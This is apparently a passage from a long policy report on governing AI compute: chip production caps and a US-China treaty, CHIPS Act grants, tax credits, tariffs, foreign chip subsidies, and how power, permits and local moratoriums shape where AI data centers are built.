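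Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in existence might let a country break out too quickly for others to stop it. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep both, because existing AI services are valuable and because they expect inspections and the threat of penalties to be enough. They propose an optional limit on chip production to stop the overhang from growing.

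Such a limit would do much more harm than a pause on training, because it would affect hospitals and weather forecasters as well as AI laboratories and delay any benefits they would get from more computing power. If governments held the world at 16 million H100-equivalents and chips lasted four years, factories could make 4 million a year, slightly more than the 3.4 million American chips that companies asked to ship to China in six months. The limit would also have to apply to total computing power rather than the number of chips, because a B300 has more than three times the TPP of an H100, so replacing old chips one for one would increase the total.

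The overhang is therefore a good reason to avoid a pause that covers only training and might end suddenly. It is a weaker objection to a short pause with a planned, gradual end, particularly if researchers can use the time to make existing models safer. The longer governments expect a pause to last, the stronger the case for limiting chips despite the drawbacks.

### What companies and governments have done

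On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports that they want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not request an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They mainly ask for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request does not mention chips, though monitoring them would be an obvious candidate for the "technical and governance tools" the signers have in mind.

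OpenAI helped word the statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Competing companies can benefit from a statement like this even if none of them changes its plans, so it is better evidence of what their employees fear than of what the companies would accept.

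In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement, and neither mentions chips. Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

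Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS announced its remote access rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

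The day after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but did not explain what these would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the same briefing, he said he wanted China to have only older American chips. So for now, the two governments discuss AI safety as a shared problem and chips as a matter of rivalry. They expected to meet again in Miami in December.

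### Whether a joint limit is possible

A company or country that slows down alone may just fall behind its competitors. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up within a couple of years.

The two governments would also have to agree on how much computing power each could have. Based on the rough shares in the previous section, freezing current stocks would leave China with a fifth of what the United States has. Equal limits would require the United States to give up its lead. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for strict numerical limits. The treaty made several powers scrap warships, but it allowed Japan only three-fifths of the American tonnage in large warships,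 and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave.

Barnett cites the START treaties as a more encouraging precedent. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But nuclear weapons are easier to tell apart from civilian goods than AI chips are, and neither superpower's economy depended on building more of them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. The September agreement could lead to such steps, but it contains no promise to limit anything.

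The United States could slow down without China's agreement if it had a large enough lead. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong export controls and very good protection against model theft might make this possible for a time. A lead of about seven months would allow only a short slowdown, and every chip sale or stolen model would shorten it further.

### Whether restraint is a mistake

Other opponents would reject a limit even if China agreed to it. VOA reports that President Trump calls AI "almost completely good" and opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it, although he also says that people must watch it carefully. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, slowing American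 companies would leave the country more exposed to attack, and delaying medical or scientific advances would also lead to deaths.

Scher and colleagues answer that defenders cannot always keep up. Someone with a more capable model could attack computer networks before their owners had fixed the weaknesses, and there may be no affordable defence against some biological weapons. These risks are a reason for caution about particular abilities, but they support a worldwide cap only if those abilities come with general progress in AI and governments can't control them separately.

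A system that tracks chips, approves training runs and interviews researchers could also help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think the present course is worse, since it could leave a handful of people controlling the world's most powerful technology. Their argument depends on how soon that technology arrives and how powerful it is. Someone who expects it to come later or be less powerful than they do has much less reason to accept the surveillance. Even so, counting chips and developing ways to monitor them would cost little compared with the cap itself.

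## Paying for chip factories in a chosen place

Most governments with a chip industry pay companies to make more chips at home, whereas the treaty in the previous section would limit production. They mainly want a supply that would survive a war or blockade around Taiwan. The United States had around 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). In December 2025, the Commerce Department found that the country fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions On Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026). These figures cover all chips, not just those for AI.

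### Why companies build elsewhere

Building a chip factory in the United States costs at least 30% more than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and up to 50% more than in China, according to Tech Times' *Chip Industry Presses Congress to Extend the Tax Credit* (2026). These figures are similar to those in a 2020 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which counted ten years of running costs as well as construction. That study attributed 40–70% of the gap to subsidies in other countries. SIA lobbies for American subsidies, so it has an interest in showing a large gap.

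An established chipmaking region has nearby suppliers of gases, chemicals and spare parts, and engineers who have already built several factories. TSMC is building a factory for advanced chips in Kumamoto, Japan, next to one that makes older chips. The Congressional Research Service suggests that TSMC may have chosen the site partly because its first project there went well and left it with good local suppliers and partners.

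In July 2023, TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona because too few local workers knew how to install the equipment. It planned to bring in workers from Taiwan, but construction unions objected, and the two sides did not settle the dispute until December. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects 67,000 of the industry's new American jobs to go unfilled by 2030.

Permits and local opposition can add further delay. Micron needed an environmental review before it could fill more than 200 acres of wetland for its factories in New York State. The packaging company Amkor moved its Arizona site after residents worried about chemicals in the water supply, although the city attributed the move to demand and a larger project. TSMC introduces a new manufacturing process every two or three years, so a factory that opens two years late may miss most of a process generation.

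### Grants

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion, with $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research, and the rest for defence, international and training programmes. The Commerce Department signed its first final award for a factory in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed.

By mid-July 2026 the department had awarded $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. It had paid out only $13.1 billion by April. Intel received $7.9 billion of that under special terms, and the other companies received $5.2 billion, about 22% of what they had been awarded.

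Companies have to build before they are paid. Each project has milestones, such as installing equipment or reaching a minimum output. A company loses nothing by missing a milestone's expected date, but it forfeits the payment if it misses the later due date. The department can also demand its money back if the whole project isn't finished by a final date. Companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones by April, all of them before the due date but only about half by the expected date. Of the 125 remaining milestones, nine were already past their expected dates.

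The table shows the largest awards for advanced processors and memory, plus Amkor's for packaging. TSMC's and SK hynix's include loans.

| Company | Award | Main product | Change in opening date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | Advanced processors | First Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025; second from 2026 to 2028, then back to 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Advanced processors | Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 |
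| Micron | $6.4 billion | Memory | First New York factory from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Advanced processors | Taylor, Texas, factory from 2024 to 2025, as announced in 2023 |
| SK hynix | $1.0 billion | High-bandwidth memory | None reported |
| Amkor | $0.4 billion | Packaging | Arizona plant from 2027 to 2028 |

The grant programme may have caused some of these delays. TSMC said it postponed its second factory partly because its award was uncertain, and the trade press reported that Samsung was pressing Washington to pay sooner. Companies that want money have reason to make such complaints, but two years is a long time to leave them uncertain about their grants.

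Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in June 2025 that a grant of 4% or less of a project's cost seemed "more appropriate" than some of the grants his predecessors had agreed to. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4% by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million after making that promise. Samsung's grant was still 12.8% of its planned investment. A low percentage could mean that taxpayers got good value or that the company would have built the factory without the grant.

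### The investment tax credit

A tax credit leaves the choice of project to companies. Under Section 48D of the tax code, any company that builds a chip factory in the United States can claim a share of the cost, and if the credit exceeds the company's tax bill, the government pays the difference in cash. The CHIPS Act set the share at 25%. In July 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for property that comes into use after 2025.

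Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, all of which qualifies, and that this is 30% more than the $15.4 billion the company would pay in Taiwan.

| | 25% credit | 35% credit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| Cost to the company after the credit | $15 billion | $13 billion |
| Saving compared with building in Taiwan | $0.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Share of the ten-year cost gap covered | 54% | 76% |

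The last row assumes that running the factory for ten years costs another $20 billion, also 30% more than in Taiwan, which brings the total gap to $9.2 billion. Even the old credit covered the gap in construction costs, but if running costs are also 30% higher, neither credit rate covers the total gap without a grant or lower local taxes.

The higher rate also rewarded some decisions that companies had already made. A company that began a $20 billion factory in 2023 and opened it in 2026 gained an extra $2 billion, although it had committed to the project long before Congress raised the rate. The change also gave companies about to finish factories in late 2025 a reason to delay opening them until January.

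Construction must begin by 31 December 2026. Congress had not extended that deadline by 26 November, according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026). The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's tax committee both support an extension, and a government funding bill due by 11 December could include one. But Democrats may prefer to negotiate after they take control of Congress in January, and Congress often lets tax breaks expire and then renews them retroactively.

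A company can meet the deadline with little of its factory built. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains that it can either start significant physical work, such as pouring a foundation, or spend 5% of the total cost. Clearing the site and getting permits do not count as physical work. For a $20 billion factory, spending $1 billion in 2026 would secure a credit of $7 billion. If the final cost rose to $25 billion, that $1 billion would be 4% of the total and the company would fail the 5% test.

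After breaking ground, a company has up to ten years to start using the factory, as long as work on it continues. The deadline for breaking ground therefore gives companies a strong reason to start in December 2026 rather than March 2027, but much less reason to produce chips sooner. A surge of groundbreakings in late 2026 followed by few in 2027 would show that companies had started earlier to meet the deadline, but it would not prove that the credit had produced more factories.

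The credit has no fixed budget. Congress's official estimate in 2022 was $24.3 billion over about ten years. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, the Cato Institute, which opposes subsidies in general, adds up later official estimates to more than $70 billion, even if the credit expires on time. It also cites an outside estimate of $205.6 billion, which it considers too high. The $70 billion figure is nearly twice the $39 billion that the CHIPS Act set aside for factories.

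### Loans and state shareholdings

A loan costs taxpayers little if the borrower repays it, but it is little help to a company like TSMC, which can borrow cheaply on its own. A more recent approach is for the government to buy part of the chipmaker. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's grants into a 9.9% stake in the company, worth $8.9 billion at the time. The stake was funded with $5.7 billion not yet paid from Intel's factory grant and $3.2 billion from a military programme called Secure Enclave.

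In return, the government dropped the milestones Intel had not yet reached. It agreed to treat all six of Intel's projects as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so the Commerce Department counted the projects as finished on the day it changed the agreement, although the Ohio factory is not due to open until 2030. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones, according to GAO.

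Taxpayers now own shares in Intel that could rise in value, which an ordinary grant would not have given them. But the grant was meant to get factories built, and the government gave up most of its power to require that. It kept one safeguard, the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the arrangement was meant to deter a sale, but it does not stop Intel from keeping the business and delaying a factory.

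The Commerce Department has since asked other companies for shares. USA Rare Earth, which plans to mine minerals and make magnets, gave it $277 million of shares for a $277 million grant. Because the government receives shares worth as much as the grant, it is making an investment rather than paying a subsidy. This can rescue a company that can't raise money elsewhere, but it does little to offset a healthy chipmaker's higher costs in America. The government also becomes a part-owner of companies whose rivals it taxes and whose exports it licenses.

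### Tariffs with exemptions for investors

A tariff can push companies to build in the United States without public spending, because it makes imported chips more expensive but not domestic ones. President Trump has preferred tariffs to grants. In August 2025 he threatened a 100% tariff on chips but said companies that had committed to building in the country would be exempt, according to *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026).

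The tariff he imposed in January 2026 is much narrower. It charges 25% on chips in two ranges, which Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* sets out:

| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

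The administration had agreed to let China buy these chips, and it collects its share of those sales through the tariff. The H100's memory is too slow for the first range, and the B300 is too powerful for either range. Even an H200 is exempt if it is going to a startup, a research project, a government agency or an American data center that needs more than 100 megawatts.

The tariff therefore does almost nothing to move factories. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, and importers paid hardly any of this duty. A 25% tariff on all of them would have raised $35.8 billion in six months, more than all the CHIPS Act factory grants so far. The American companies building AI data centers would probably have borne most of the cost.

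Buyers still can't be sure the exemption will last. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a report on the data-center chip market by 1 July. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found that the report was still unpublished in late August. Stan cites an estimate that a 25% tariff on data-center chips would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. The estimate comes from a trade association for technology companies, many of which would have to pay the tariff.

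In September, the Commerce Secretary said that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing and that others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that a separate set of tariffs, proposed in late November, mostly leaves out chips, servers and chipmaking equipment. The administration must make a final decision on the proposed tariffs by 11 March 2027.

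For now, the threat of a broad tariff may matter more than the narrow one in force. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) reports that the day after the January announcement, the United States and Taiwan agreed on $250 billion of new Taiwanese investment and at least $250 billion of credit guarantees. In return, Taiwanese companies would get relief from chip tariffs. As the Commerce Department outlined it, a company building an American factory could import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times once it was finished. This gives companies a reason to build, but also a reason to announce large factories and build them slowly. If the broad tariff never comes, companies may decide the relief isn't worth the cost of building.

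### Guaranteed purchases

Grants, credits and tariff relief make a factory cheaper, but they don't guarantee customers. Intel said in July 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio factory if it could not attract more customers. TSMC, by contrast, sped up work on its second Arizona factory, which an executive attributed to demand for AI chips. A government could address this directly by promising to buy a certain number of chips.

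US government purchases helped start the chip industry. In the early 1960s, the Apollo and Minuteman missile programmes bought most of the integrated circuits that companies made. The government now buys far fewer chips than cloud companies do, so it would be hard to fill an advanced factory with its orders alone. The closest modern equivalent is the Secure Enclave programme, which pays Intel to maintain a supply of advanced chips for the military. Under a larger guarantee for AI chips, the government would have to buy chips that nobody else wanted if the factory opened two years late.

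Governments can also encourage private customers to commit. In September 2025, weeks after the US government became a shareholder in Intel, Nvidia agreed to develop products that Intel would help make. Whether the agreement fills any part of Intel's Ohio factory depends on later orders.

### How much investment the subsidies added

To judge a subsidy, one needs to know what companies would have built without it. Jack Salmon, whose work the Cato Institute cites, matched CHIPS Act grants with the dates companies announced their projects. Of the grant money he could match, 65% went to projects announced before the act became law, and 27% to projects announced before the bill was introduced. TSMC, for example, announced its Arizona factory in May 2020.

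Companies knew that Congress was considering subsidies and may have announced projects in the hope of getting them, so these dates don't show that the money was wasted. A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, described by the Congressional Research Service, found that hiring by American chip companies began to rise in June 2021, when the Senate passed an early version of the law. GlobalFoundries committed to a second factory in New York State in July 2021 but reportedly waited for the CHIPS Act before submitting its construction plans.

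The Cato Institute replies that the tax credit excluded spending before August 2022, so a company that expected the credit should have waited to build. Yet when the law passed, companies were already spending $45 billion a year to build computer and electronics factories, more than six times the rate of early 2021. This argument is good for the credit but weaker for grants, which could reward a project already under way. The construction figures also include battery plants.

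The 65% figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of grant money that paid for investment already planned, since some of those plans might have shrunk or collapsed without the grants. If the same proportion applied to the tax credit, only 35% of the investment would be additional. A 35% credit on a $20 billion factory would then cost the government $7 billion and produce, on average, $7 billion of extra investment. That is one dollar per extra dollar of investment, compared with 71 cents at the old 25% rate.

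Subsidies for chip factories cost a lot per job. TSMC expected to create about 6,000 permanent jobs in Arizona when it planned to invest $65 billion there. The Peterson Institute estimated TSMC's tax credit at $16.25 billion, or 25% of the investment, and the company also received a $6.6 billion grant. Together, these subsidies come to about $3.8 million per job, even if none of the jobs would have existed without them. Retraining programmes cost far less per job. Only the value of a secure chip supply could justify spending this much, and nobody has measured that value convincingly.

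### What the new factories make

By January 2025, about 59% of the grant money had gone to projects for the most advanced processors, 20% to advanced memory, and 10% to older kinds of chips. The first category includes processors for phones and laptops as well as AI chips, and there is no official breakdown between them.

TSMC's Arizona factory makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the company does not publish how many. TSMC originally planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's, or about 30 B300s, which use two dies each. The factory also makes chips for Apple and others, but if it made only B300s, 20,000 wafers would be enough for about 600,000 a month before subtracting the faulty ones. A single large factory could therefore supply a substantial share of the world's AI processors.

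A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and most of both still comes from Asia. SK hynix's plant in Indiana is not yet producing, Micron's first New York factory is due in 2030, and Amkor's packaging plant is due in 2028. TSMC has also announced packaging plants in Arizona. Until enough of these plants are open, a war that closed Taiwan's ports would leave Arizona with wafers it could not turn into many usable AI chips.

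The US Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for chip research, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and cancelled or paused its awards for packaging research. It also shut down the non-profit that ran the national research center, after concluding that the previous administration had set it up illegally. GAO estimates that the shutdown alone lost at least two years of planning and $64 million.

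The latest factory awards do even less for AI hardware. Of the $765 million in grants that the department awarded between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, $537 million went to companies that process minerals or make magnets. The rest paid for power semiconductors, which control electric current in cars and industrial equipment. These subsidies may be sensible, since shortages of simple chips stopped car factories in 2021, but they should not be counted as progress on AI chips.

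### Subsidies in Europe and Asia

The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims to give the EU 20% of world chip production by 2030. The European Court of Auditors concluded in April 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach that target. It cited a European Commission forecast in which the share rises only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7%. Other countries are expanding too, so the EU would need about four times as much capacity to reach 20%. The Commission also controls only about 5% of the €86 billion of funding expected under the act, and depends on national governments and companies for the rest.

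In July 2025, Intel dropped its plan for a large factory complex in Magdeburg, for which Germany had offered about €10 billion. TSMC and three European companies are building a factory in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid, but it will make older types of chips for cars and industrial machines. Those chips suit Europe's main chip buyers but will not give the EU a supply of AI processors. The European Commission began consulting on a successor to the European Chips Act in September 2025.

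Japan has supported both an experienced manufacturer and a new one. It helped pay for TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, which opened on schedule in 2024. It is also funding Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that wants to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips on the northern island of Hokkaido in 2027, using technology from IBM. By 2025 the government had promised Rapidus about ¥1.7 trillion (roughly $12 billion). If Rapidus succeeded, the world would have another source of the most advanced processors. But the company started with no experience of mass production, and large customers have little reason to leave TSMC for an untested supplier.

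South Korea already has Samsung and SK hynix, so it mainly pays to keep their investment at home. In early 2025 it raised its tax credit for large chipmakers from 15% to 20%. China's national chip fund buys shares in companies, and its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Foreign controls on chipmaking equipment limit what that money can buy. Chinese local governments have also backed projects that failed. A company in Wuhan announced a 128 billion yuan project to make advanced processors, and the local government took the company over in 2020 before it had produced any.

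When several governments bid for the same few companies, they may pay more per factory without getting many more factories. South Korea and the United States both raised their credits in the first seven months of 2025. Signs of this competition include companies postponing decisions while they compare offers, and governments raising their rates when a rival does, even though demand is already strong.

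Subsidies may waste less money if the knowledge gained from them spreads. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) modelled how chipmakers' costs fall as they gain experience, and how much that experience helps producers in other countries. Their preliminary estimates suggest that companies learn less from experience than people assume, but that much of the benefit crosses borders, partly because chip designers pass on what they learn when they work with different foundries. A subsidy in Arizona could therefore lower costs in Taiwan, which is good for the world but weakens the argument that the paying country will gain a lasting advantage.

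Taiwan has long kept TSMC's newest manufacturing process at home. In late 2025, officials described a rule that would require factories abroad to stay two generations behind, instead of one. TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process in Taiwan around then. Blackwell chips use a version of the older 4-nanometre process, so the rule does not prevent Nvidia from making them in Arizona. Their successor, Vera Rubin, needs 3-nanometre production, which TSMC plans for its second Arizona factory in 2027. Whether a two-generation rule would allow that depends on what Taiwan counts as a generation.

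## Steering where data centers are built and who gets computing time

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* argues that power determines where companies build AI data centers. Developers also want fast network links, cheap land and low flood risk, but Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, describes power as the dominant constraint.

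Companies can build a data center faster than utilities can supply it with power. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Ma compared US counties before and after their first data center and found that local generating capacity rose about three years later. The estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero, but three years is a plausible time for planning and building a power plant. Virginia has more data centers than any other state. JLARC, the commission that audits state programs for Virginia's legislature, concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that it would be very difficult to build enough power infrastructure for all the expected demand, and difficult to build enough for even half.

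A data center's location within a grid also affects how much electricity demand goes unmet. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) modelled the same new demand at six places in Texas. A 0.5-gigawatt data center at Childress, a small town in the north, left 496 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet, about 11% of what such a center would use in a year at full power. The shortfall varied nearly 1,000-fold between sites. Either new transmission lines or gas plants at the data centers eliminated it at every site.

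Local governments control much of the rest through building and water permits. A data center normally also needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel.

### What a 100-megawatt site can run

Nvidia's B300 chip is rated at 1,400 watts, according to a chart by the bank MUFG (2026), but the rest of the server, the network equipment and the cooling also need power. Epoch AI estimates that a server uses 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips, that all the computing equipment uses 1.14 times as much as the servers, and that the whole site uses 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. These multiply to 2.44, so a site needs about 3.4 kilowatts for each B300.

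| Chip | Rated power (watts) | Power including cooling (watts) | Chips on 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1,708 | 58,500 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 3,416 | 29,300 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,300 | 5,612 | 17,800 |

Epoch AI based the multipliers on Nvidia's GB200 systems, which are closely related to the B300. The multipliers overstate how many H100s the site could hold, because H100 servers use more power for parts other than the chips. At 10.2 kilowatts per DGX H100 server, the site would hold about 49,000 H100s. A cloud company with very efficient cooling could fit about 34,000 B300s instead of 29,300.

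If the grid connection arrives two years after the site is ready for its B300s, the owner loses 513 million chip-hours. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt, the site costs $3 billion, or $2.90 per chip-hour over four years of constant use. Those lost hours are therefore worth about $1.5 billion, half the cost of the site. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, the chips would have performed 3.3 × 10²⁷ operations in those two years, enough for 33 training runs at the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

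An owner that has not yet bought its chips loses less from a delay, because it can buy better ones later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, a site that opened two years late could do 1.8 times as much work with the same power. It would still need two and a half years after opening to match the total work done by a site that had opened on time and kept its old chips.

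The owner can also send its chips to another site. So while chips are scarce, a slow grid in one country mostly moves computing elsewhere. It reduces the world's total computing only if power is short in the other places too. Companies may also split a training run across several sites to get around a local power shortage.

### Faster permits and cheaper power in chosen places

President Trump's executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers, including those that need more than 100 megawatts, and to make federal land available. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites, among them Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Idaho National Laboratory. Such sites are large and have a single owner, and some already have strong transmission lines. But most American data centers are on private land, where state and local authorities issue most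 permits and the utility decides when to connect a data center to the grid, so the order can shorten only part of the wait.

In January 2025 the British government announced AI growth zones, where data centers get easier planning approval and help connecting to the grid. In November 2025 it added electricity discounts that depend on location. From April 2027, data centers in Scottish zones are due to get up to £24 off each megawatt-hour, with smaller discounts in northern England. A 100-megawatt Scottish site running at full power would save up to £21 million a year. Scotland often has more wind power than the network can carry south, so data centers there can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. The discount gives developers a reason to build where the grid has spare capacity, which a uniform statewide tax break does not.

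### Texas: deposits, then a pause

By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects were asking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) puts their combined demand at 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers. The grid's record peak, set that July, was 91 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including cooling. The proposed Texas data centers had requested 14 times as much, so most of the projects are unlikely to be built. Developers have good reason to apply for more connections than they need, because a place in the queue is valuable and cheap to hold.

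Texas tried to make it more expensive to hold a place in the queue for a grid connection. Projects of 75 megawatts or more go through a joint study. To enter the first round, called Batch Zero, most had to provide $50,000 of security per megawatt by 24 July. Under draft rules described in The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of what remained. A 100-megawatt project would require $5 million of security, and the developer would lose at least $4 million of it by withdrawing. That should discourage a speculator with no customers, but it is less than 0.2% of the finished site's cost, so a large company could still afford to hold places for several projects and build only one.

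On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving data center connections until they had audited every project in the queue. The order set no end date. Developers must report their expected power and water use, any on-site power plants, tax breaks and other public funding, plans to limit noise and traffic, and who owns the project (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). The list does not include the customers who would use the chips. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, postponed Batch Zero. Policy watchers doubted that the audits would do much to curb growth (Cobler, *Data center audit lacks specifics*, 2026).

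The pause applies only to grid connections through ERCOT. About 50 Texas counties are outside ERCOT's region, and a data center anywhere in the state can avoid the order by generating all its own power. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as the remaining workaround. Even an expensive gas plant may be worth buying for a company losing more than $60 million worth of use a month. The pause could therefore lead companies to replace grid connections with gas turbines without moving many data centers out of Texas.

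### Local bans and where the demand goes

New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July 2026. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, counts more than 100 communities with moratoriums and over 300 state bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause all new large AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. Most bans come from concern about water, noise or utility bills, but this one would restrict construction to slow AI itself.

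*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, a more favourable result than their opponents suggest. Developers prefer places where they expect cheap power, which could make data centers' effect on rates look better than it is, so the study used a statistical method designed to remove this bias. New customers can lower rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs while it has spare capacity, but future supply limits could reverse the result, according to the study. The Texas model suggests that when supply is limited, data centers raise household bills mainly by pushing up wholesale electricity prices, which would happen even if developers had to pay for their own power lines.

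A ban on new data centers can push demand into a neighboring country. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their power use. InfoCom's *Οι τεχνολογικοί κολοσσοί θα πληρώνουν περισσότερο για ενέργεια στη Μαλαισία* (2025) reports that the moratorium boosted construction in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which by early 2025 had 22 data centers operating and eight more under construction. The ban was only one cause, since Johor also had cheap land and labour, and US export controls later sent Chinese customers there. But the ban came before most of the boom, and Johor appealed to builders in large part because it was close to Singapore.

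Singapore now approves data centers selectively. In 2023 it chose four applicants to build about 80 megawatts in total, after asking for high energy efficiency and wider economic benefits. Together, the four would have less power than the single site in the example above. Conditions like these let a small country choose which data centers it gets, and the rest go to its neighbours.

Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, and is now trying to find out which are real and what they contain. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that the planned disclosures of chip imports and power use would also cover locations and large customers. Operators would also have to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, so a company that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for 100.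 This would discourage hoarding more than the Texas deposit does, because companies would keep paying for as long as the capacity was idle.

The disclosures will cover only chips under US export controls, the trade minister says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The data center bill may not reach Parliament until 2027. His ministry did not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Power records would be a weak check on the chip numbers, since 100 megawatts could power either 49,000 H100s or 29,300 B300s.

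### Whether tax breaks change the choice

In the United States, 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). Most exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year and $1.6 billion in the most recent year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). In Ohio, the cost passed $1.5 billion in 2025. At least 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose, according to a Good Jobs First investigation cited by Fortune (2026).

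The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), by University of Georgia researchers, estimated that 30% of the state's data centers were there because of its tax exemption for data centers and that the rest would exist without it. Georgia gave up $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year and got back $41.5 million in tax from the activity attributed to the exemption. That activity also added about $1.3 billion to the state's economy, most of it from construction. The exemption was also meant to steer data centers into rural counties, and the auditor calls its success in doing so mixed.

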